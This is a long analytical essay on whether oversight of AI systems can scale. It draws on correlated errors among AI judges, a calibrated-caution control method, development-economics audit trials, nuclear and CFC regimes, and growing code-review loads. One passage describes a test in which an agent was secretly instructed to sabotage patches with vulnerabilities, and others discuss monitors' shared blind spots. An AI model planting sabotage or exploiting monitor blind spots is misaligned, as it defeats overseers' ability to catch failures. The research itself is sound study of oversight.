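Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel really contains. The formula is

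effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another, φ was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

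Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many sentences on which those people disagreed, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity probably isn't the main cause of the panel's low number of effective votes, because the panel had only 2.0 on a different test where it was 93% accurate. People were less alike, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tasks.

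Choosing a different kind of overseer may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements, and found that both kinds made some of the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident mistakes made by one specialised judge. Possible causes include similar training and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but the data can't distinguish between them.

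Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why variety does so little. If two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Two overseers that each miss 10% of cases with a correlation of 0.36 therefore both miss the same 4.2% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. But if the more independent overseer misses 15%, the shared misses rise to 4.3%, so the company gains nothing. Gorbett and colleagues found roughly this pattern in tests of 15 openly available models. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method,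 shared misses rose slightly.

Correlation matters even more as the number of overseers grows. Suppose that every model misses the same 3% of failures, and that each independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total to 10%. The correlation between any two models is then about 0.28, well within the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured. Three overseers together miss just over 3% of failures, about thirty times the 0.1% that three independent ones would miss, and a hundred overseers would still miss 3%.

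Companies usually don't know the right answers when they deploy overseers, so shared misses are hard to detect. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each overseer about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two overseers accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody has checked which claim is true. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for shared misses. But the test detects nothing if both overseers accept the false claim and reject the true one, so an overseer trained to avoid contradicting itself could do well while making just as many mistakes.

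### A guarantee on the average

If nobody can be sure how reliable each overseer is, another option is to measure the final results and adjust the agent's freedom to match. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee.

At each step, an agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One must be a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Weaker overseers also score the actions, and the method adds up how far their scores for each action differ from their scores for the default. It multiplies this total by a caution level, λ, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness, and chooses the action with the highest remainder. After seeing whether the action caused a failure, it updates the caution level:

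new λ = λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, α is the failure rate people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. When α is 5%, one failure raises λ as much as nineteen safe actions lower it.

The guarantee follows from the fact that λ can't rise for ever. Above some level, λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the agent always chooses the safe default and λ falls again. Since λ rises with every failure, a ceiling on λ is also a ceiling on the number of failures. Starting from λ₀, the failure rate over *T* actions is at most

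α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*.

If (λ̄ − λ₀)/η is 10 and the target is 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

In a test on 300 real software problems, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, with secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in about half of the most thorough ones. Ten weaker overseers reviewed each patch, and each saw only four other files from the project. With a 5% target for failures, the method chose a sabotaged patch for 5.0% of the problems. It solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the safe default and 29.0% for always choosing the most thorough patch, which was sabotaged 55% of the time. Poor overseers leave the guarantee intact but make the agent more cautious, which in this test removed most of the benefit of using the better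 agent.

The conditions are harder to meet outside a test. A safe default must always exist, but stopping work may be harmful in a hospital or a power station. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and somebody must find out whether each action caused a failure. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when reports are delayed or contain random errors that cancel out. But if the observer consistently misses half of the failures, a 5% target allows a true rate of about 10%. Using another AI system as the observer would bring back the problem of shared blind spots.

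Because the method measures results directly, its guarantee doesn't weaken with each layer of management or each link in a chain of AI systems. But it controls only the average failure rate, so at a firm that merges 30,000 changes a day, a 1% target would still allow 300 failures daily. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because the agent becomes more cautious only after a failure. They recommend separate checks on individual actions for those cases.

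## Do mechanisms that work in trials survive when institutions run them?

Overman and Bayati's guarantee holds only while someone keeps finding out which actions failed and the company keeps applying the rule. Most oversight schemes depend on a similar condition, and a laboratory test can't show whether an institution will keep meeting it. Development economists have come closer to showing this by running field experiments in which real officials, nurses and factory owners faced new forms of checking. In a few cases, someone tracked what happened to the scheme after the trial ended.

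### Audits that people expect

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. In 2003 and 2004, the villages were surfacing dirt roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800. Before work began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The other 325 villages faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4%. Engineers later took samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had really cost, and compared this with each village's accounts.

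On average, 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages without a promised audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points. His estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 points, depending on which items he counts and how he adjusts for differences between areas. The lowest estimate could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself, since villages that auditors visited only after construction did as well as those they also visited during it.

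The result is encouraging partly because the auditors came from the government's usual audit agency. Many people considered that agency corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* by J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises such trials. J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption* puts the cost of each audit at 500 dollars and the net gain at 245 dollars. The programme funded about 15,000 villages a year, so auditing every one would cost 7.5 million dollars. The cost would grow in proportion to the number of villages, which is a scaling exponent of 1.

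Even when an audit was certain to happen, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported some fault in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the faults were procedural, such as an expenditure ledger kept incorrectly (half of villages) or a tender that broke the rules (38%). Findings like these seldom support a prosecution. The auditors also didn't look at who got the jobs, and officials facing an audit hired more of their own relatives. The experiment covered only one road per village, so it can't show how much further officials would adapt over ten years of audits.

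Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Research staff handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending barely changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their pay. They had no effect on missing spending on materials. Materials made up three-quarters of the budget, and no single villager had much reason to check them. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, bypassing the village government. Oversight that depends on complaints is also weak when no one person has much reason to check, and this problem appeared here in villages of about 2,500 adults.

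Brazil has run audits on a much larger scale and for much longer than any trial. In 2003, its federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams to examine how each had spent federal money. By February 2015, it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* gives a municipality's chance of selection as 1.3% in any one lottery, but between 8.6% and 26.4% over a mayor's term, depending on the state.

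Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. A lottery determined which municipalities had been audited earlier, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. Where local media could spread the news, an audit of a neighbouring municipality lowered corruption by 7.5%.

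The comparison isolates what mayors learned from an audit in their own town. Both groups lived under the same lottery and faced the same risk of a future audit, so it would miss any effect that the lottery had on all of them equally. It therefore doesn't show that the programme cut corruption nationwide by 8%, as people sometimes claim, and the national effect could be larger or smaller. Avis and colleagues cite a separate experiment on the threat of an audit. In 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

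The Brazilian audit scheme depended on other institutions. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption, and J-PAL notes that this effect occurred mostly in municipalities with a court district. The audits had no detectable effect on plain mismanagement. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. Brazil's lottery may explain some of the difference, because mayors there could not predict when they would be audited.

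### Exempt days

A less successful case comes from Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where nurses at rural health centres were absent more than half the time. In 2006 the district's health administration agreed to dock their pay based on attendance records collected by a local charity, Seva Mandir. The charity bolted a register to the wall of each centre and supplied a tamper-proof time stamp, which the nurse had to use three times on each monitored day. A nurse who missed more than half of these days in a month lost pay for every absence, and was suspended after a second such month.

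*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) used unannounced visits to compare 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres under this scheme with 39 others. From May to October, nurses were present on 59% of monitored days in the first group and 30% in the second. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both. The paper describes the early gap as significant at the 5% level, but the printed standard error puts it just short of that threshold, and the comparison centres had no checks before September. A parallel scheme for second nurses at larger centres lasted longer and ended the same way.

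The time-stamp machines kept working, except for some that looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. A nurse could claim an "exempt day" for a meeting or fieldwork, and her superiors at the nearest larger health centre decided whether to accept it. Attendance fell steadily, but recorded absences did not rise, because more of the missed days were recorded as exempt days or machine failures. Anyone who looked only at the official absence figures would have thought the scheme was still working. Few nurses lost pay in the later months, although the rules remained officially in force throughout.

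Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials could not openly refuse a scheme that the head of the district wanted, but had to live with the nurses who hated it. Accepting the nurses' excuses satisfied both. Patients did not object either. Most households had already given up on public clinics and paid for private healers or doctors, and the number of patients did not rise even while the nurses were turning up. This fits the incentive account of why oversight fails better than the capacity account, because the officials had the data every month and could easily have checked whether a meeting had really taken place.

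The early results may have been better than a government could achieve without a charity's help. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) comes close to testing this. It compares teachers hired on identical short-term contracts by an international charity and by the government. The contracts were meant to make teachers answerable for their work, because schools could decline to renew them. Of 192 schools, 64 got a teacher through the charity, 64 got one through the government and 64 got none. Test scores rose significantly in the charity's schools but did not rise in the government's.

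J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports several differences in how the two ran the programme:

| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers present in class | 72.7% | 62.8% |
| Average delay in pay | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96.1% | 85% |

These gaps look too small to explain why a clear gain disappeared. Politics probably mattered more. The government's plans for a national programme alarmed the teachers' union, which demanded permanent posts for everyone on a short contract. Government-hired teachers were then less likely to believe that their jobs depended on performance. *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the failure partly to political forces that the expansion set off. A trial in a few dozen schools would not normally provoke a national union, so this kind of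 effect is hard to see until a mechanism grows.

Scores did rise by 0.53 standard deviations in one government-run version, which combined higher pay, central hiring and training for school committees. But only four schools had that combination, so the result shows at most that governments are not bound to fail.

### What Gujarat kept

The trial most relevant to AI concerns auditors paid by the firms they audit. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, and until 2015 each factory chose its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that a factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping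 some of them. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

For two years, about half of 473 factories were audited under different rules. The researchers assigned each an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid more to the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'. False reports that a factory had met the standard fell by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

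Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same auditor reported higher pollution where the factory had not chosen or paid him. Much of the difference therefore came from the rules rather than the auditors' character. Auditors under the new rules were still not fully honest, since 39% of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the independent readings. The trial cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because every factory in the new scheme was subject to all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for instance, a factory could still pay an auditor on the side.

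*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which supported the trial, describes how Gujarat adopted only part of the scheme. The state's pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat visits in 2012, waited three years for the High Court to agree, and then introduced the first two. In 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports at their desks, and nobody was going back to the factories to repeat the readings. A former official said the board had taken up the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but made no changes.

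India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules, which came into force in August 2025.

| Part of the trial | Gujarat, statewide, by 2019 | India's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Yes | Yes, but the auditor's duties also include audits that a company assigns |
| Fee set in advance | Yes | Left to later guidelines |
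| Repeat readings at the factory | No | No fixed rate |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Not part of the approved reform | Not mentioned |

Random assignment, the part that survived, is the cheapest to run. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's software picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the officials have any say in it. Repeat readings need staff, money and a willingness to embarrass established auditors every year. 3ie suggests that limited resources or the influence of those auditors may have held the readings back, though no official gave a reason. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues that gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could undermine the national scheme too. Random assignment with a decent fee may well be better than the old system, but the full package produced the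 80% reduction, so that figure shouldn't be credited to the version that governments have adopted.

### Effects that were never so large

Some of the apparent drop in a mechanism's effect when institutions run it occurs because early evidence overstated the effect. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including all those run by two large government units in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government units.

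*Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites this work as evidence that effects were smaller than expected at scale. They were smaller, but mostly for reasons other than scale. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge the two groups tried.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective publication can inflate results. Suppose a letter raises take-up by 1.5 points, and trials are so small that their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. A result must then exceed about 7.8 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only those results, the published trials will average about 9.5 points, more than six times the true effect. A government that adopts the letter will get 1.5 points, and people may wrongly blame its bureaucracy for the difference.

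Nudges are not oversight, and the trials in Java and Gujarat were much larger, so researchers would probably have published them whatever they found. Still, the risk of selective publication is enough to justify somewhat less confidence in the first trial of any new form of oversight, including one for AI. Selective publication doesn't explain the loss of effect in Udaipur and Kenya, because researchers measured that loss within the same trial.

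### Kilograms of plutonium and tonnes of CFCs

Two international regimes come closer to civilisational scale than any of these trials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals, chiefly CFCs, that were destroying the ozone layer. Unlike the time stamps in Udaipur, both have lasted for decades under ordinary institutions.

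The IAEA's task is small in the sense that matters for bandwidth. It covers roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, on a safeguards budget of about 150 million euros a year, and what it looks for has a weight. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For each site they balance the books:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

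At a power reactor, nuclear inspection mostly means counting fuel assemblies and checking seals and cameras. Inspection works less well at a plant that dissolves spent fuel and extracts plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms a year. If measurements are uncertain by 1%, the yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Measurement error grows with the plant, but the amount needed for a bomb stays at 8 kilograms. Inspectors therefore calculate the balance more often than once a year and rely heavily on cameras and seals. At a smaller Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, about 70 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because plutonium had stuck to the equipment.

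The worst failures had other causes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because their job was to verify the material Iraq had declared. States later agreed a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can choose whether to accept it. Inspectors did detect a problem in North Korea, where their samples in 1992 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The government refused further inspections, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only report a violation to governments, and it is up to them to act.

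The Montreal Protocol covered chemicals that were easier to oversee. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and substitutes were feasible. Each government reports only a few figures a year on its production, imports and exports. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and richer members paid for poorer ones to change over. Joining was therefore in almost everybody's interest. That condition was missing among the ten software firms that dropped their reviews.

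The protocol also has a check that no government controls. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so a few measuring stations can track the world total. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions soon fell back. The measurements revealed large-scale cheating that the official returns had missed, but this took about six years, and much of the increase remained unexplained because few other regions had stations close enough to locate a source.

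### Who hires the AI auditor

Audits of AI companies are moving from proposals into practice. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first American state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

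Under the Accord, the companies hire the auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. In Illinois, much depends on what "independent" comes to mean in practice. The word normally excludes auditors who own shares in the company or are employed by it, but not those whom the company selects, pays and can replace the next year. That relationship corrupted the reports in Gujarat, and it is also the usual arrangement in financial auditing. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the American securities regulator argued in 2002 for making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress left this out of the law it passed after the accounting scandals of the time.

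Concern for their reputation may keep company-paid auditors honest where bad audits come to light fairly often. A well-known firm that approved an AI system shortly before a disaster would lose far more than one client's fee, whereas the little-known auditors in Gujarat had less reputation to lose. This safeguard is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lenient auditor could go many years without being found out, and developers would prefer it in the meantime.

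Copying Gujarat's full package would not be simple either. Random assignment needs a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can yet examine a frontier model competently. If only three could, a developer would soon know all of them, and each might hope for consulting work from the companies it audits. Paying from a common pool is easier, since six companies could contribute to a fund that someone else uses to pay auditors, at no greater total cost than hiring them directly. Judging by Gujarat, repeat checks would be harder to sustain. They also matter more for AI, because an auditor's conclusion about a model is much harder to verify than a pollution reading from a chimney.

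What the auditors examine matters as much as who pays them. The Accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled which controls count as adequate. If they mainly check whether a company followed its own procedures, their findings are likely to resemble those in Java, where most villages had some paperwork out of order but missing money was harder to prove. The consequences of failing an audit matter too. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial, and Brazil's audits worked mainly where there were courts. A voluntary accord has no comparable penalty, though a company might fear the publicity or legislation that could follow if it withdrew.

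The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement between states, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, most of them in G20 countries, and a similar concentration of producers helped the Montreal Protocol. The chips and power that training requires can also be counted, much like nuclear fuel assemblies.

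These precedents apply only partly to AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so any threshold would need constant revision. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without leaving a shortfall for inspectors to find. Unreported emissions can be detected in the atmosphere whether or not a government admits to them, but AI has no equivalent. At least until someone found an independent signal, states in the compact would have to rely largely on disclosures from companies and other states, and the CFC-11 case shows that such disclosures can be very inaccurate.

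The IAEA's way of paying its inspectors would be easier to copy. Member states fund them through assessed contributions, so no inspector's salary depends on pleasing the country under inspection. A state can still refuse individual inspectors, which gives it some influence over who inspects it. Companies and governments would probably ask for the same right in an AI agreement.

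## Can people keep up with the AI systems now in use?

The auditors due at the large AI companies will find engineers who no longer read much of their own code. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity. They are a better measure of reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to read unnecessary code too. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

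### Three times the code, about as many comments

The best public data on code review come from open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest.

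These figures suggest that people write roughly as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code (2.83 × 0.36 is about 1.0, and 2.83 × 0.46 about 1.3). That would be expected if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. The calculation is rough because it combines a median for individuals with averages for whole projects. There may also be fewer comments for a given amount of code because automated reviewers now catch the simple mistakes, or because AI writes more lines to do the same job.

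The share of changes that get any human review has fallen less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without detected AI use and was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with detected use, but this gap disappears when every contributor counts equally. The share fell below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools. A firm that tracked only whether somebody reviewed each change would therefore miss most of the decline.

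Developers also supervise more work at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. Much of that output consists of intermediate steps, so researchers don't need to read all of it, but their reading speed has not increased to match.

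Laboratories have published a little about how closely people watch agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command. In March 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that users approve 93% of these requests, but that doesn't show how many they read, and most requests are probably harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, gives better evidence of how closely people watch. New users turned off the requests altogether in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if people can see the problem in time.

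Instead of reading the code, people can read the model's account of how it reached its answer, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

### Measuring whether review keeps pace

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of automation in AI research, several of which would show whether the demand for oversight is growing faster than the amount people provide. One would use software to record how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI output. Another would count the defects at each level of review and record how serious they were and when they were found. A company would also keep a list of the actions its AI systems may take without human approval.

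The measures are more useful together. If the list of unsupervised actions grows while more defects surface after release, review is probably falling behind. But the defect figures can mislead, because companies tend to read the riskiest changes most closely. Closely read work could therefore contain more defects than unread work even if reading helps. A company could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which low-risk changes get a full review.

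Chan and colleagues expect companies to regard the defect figures as moderately to highly sensitive, because the figures could expose poor oversight. Companies publish more about how well agents perform. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures don't show whether a researcher understood the result or merely saw that it worked. They add that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what level of any published measure would make it slow down.

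Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. The non-profit evaluator METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still say that the redactions mattered and share its broadest conclusions about risk, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

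### How fast the work is growing

METR also publishes the best-known estimate of the pace reviewers must keep up with. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks.

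Suppose that checking a task takes a tenth of the time a skilled person would need to do it. A 27-hour task then requires 2.7 hours of checking. If the trend continues for another year, agents will complete 270-hour tasks, each requiring 27 hours of checking. To keep the checking time per task constant, reviewers would have to become ten times as efficient every year. They also can't assume that the work is sound, because a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon.

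The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

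It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a strong reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job a company can delegate without checking the result. The lower internal figures are less reassuring about review, because agents fail more often on messy work, so each hour of output needs more checking.

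Volume can also grow faster than task length. The twelvefold rise in Anthropic's merged changes between May and September 2026 means they doubled about every five weeks. Some of the rise may come from agents splitting their work into smaller changes, but no company could hire reviewers fast enough to match even a much slower rate.

### Asking people to explain their work

If people can't read everything, a company could at least test whether they understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in October 2026, which they call a comprehension audit:

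1. An independent auditor with access to the company's systems chooses a piece of research or engineering, which may consist of hundreds of separate changes.
2. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, in which they explain the work without AI help.
3. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one of them has to give an adequate answer. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the industry could.
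4. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

The audits sample the work at random, so the number needed doesn't grow with the amount of code the company writes. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is small for a company that merges 30,000 changes a day.

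They also expect the audits to affect work that nobody audits, because an engineer who might later have to explain a change has a reason to read it beforehand. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

No laboratory has yet tried the method, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. The audits test understanding, but engineers who can explain a design perfectly may still overlook a fault in it. The audits also examine one piece of work at a time, so every team could pass while nobody understood how their work fitted together. Many of the failures involving several agents arise from how the pieces fit together. Still, the proposal has an advantage over most measures of oversight, because the company agrees in advance to slow development if staff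 no longer understand what they are approving, and to keep it slow until they do.

### Two papers a month

arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before peer review, has already had to slow its intake. Its volunteer moderators don't referee papers. They check that each one is genuine scholarly work and belongs in the right subject, which is a much lighter form of review and should be easier to scale. In October 2025 it had stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because AI had made such papers easy to produce.

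Those restrictions were not enough. According to arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, a record at the time.

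The rise in submissions in October doesn't show that the cap failed, because October has an extra day and is usually a busy month. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas doubling in two years requires an average rise of about 3% a month. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. It was never likely to reverse the growth, because it limits how much each person submits, not how many people submit, and most researchers post fewer than two papers a month anyway.

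The cap lets arXiv limit submissions when it can't assess their quality fast enough. It saves moderators' time because a computer can count a submitter's papers without assessing them. But it also delays honest researchers. A mathematician with three sound results in October has to wait to post the third, while somebody with two worthless papers can post both.

### Three hundred million videos a day

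For many years, social media companies have received more posts than people could check. TikTok removed 189 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, about 0.7% of all uploads, according to its enforcement report. That implies around 27 billion uploads, or 300 million a day. At 30 seconds per video, checking them all would take more than 300,000 moderators working eight hours a day.

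Software removed about 164 million of the 189 million videos TikTok took down, and people and other methods removed the other 25 million. TikTok later restored about 7.5 million, or 4% of the total. That percentage is a poor estimate of the error rate, because some people whose videos are wrongly removed don't appeal, and it leaves out harmful videos that neither the software nor any viewer flagged.

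A change at YouTube in 2020 gives a better idea of what people contribute. When the pandemic sent many of its moderators home, YouTube relied more heavily on automated removal and deliberately accepted more mistakes in order to catch harmful material. Its transparency reports show what happened:

| YouTube videos, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
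| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube brought back more human moderators later that year. The company had changed its tolerance for error at the same time as its staffing, and people uploaded different things during lockdown, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer moderators. But it suggests that the moderators had been preventing many wrongful removals, even though they saw only a small share of what people posted.

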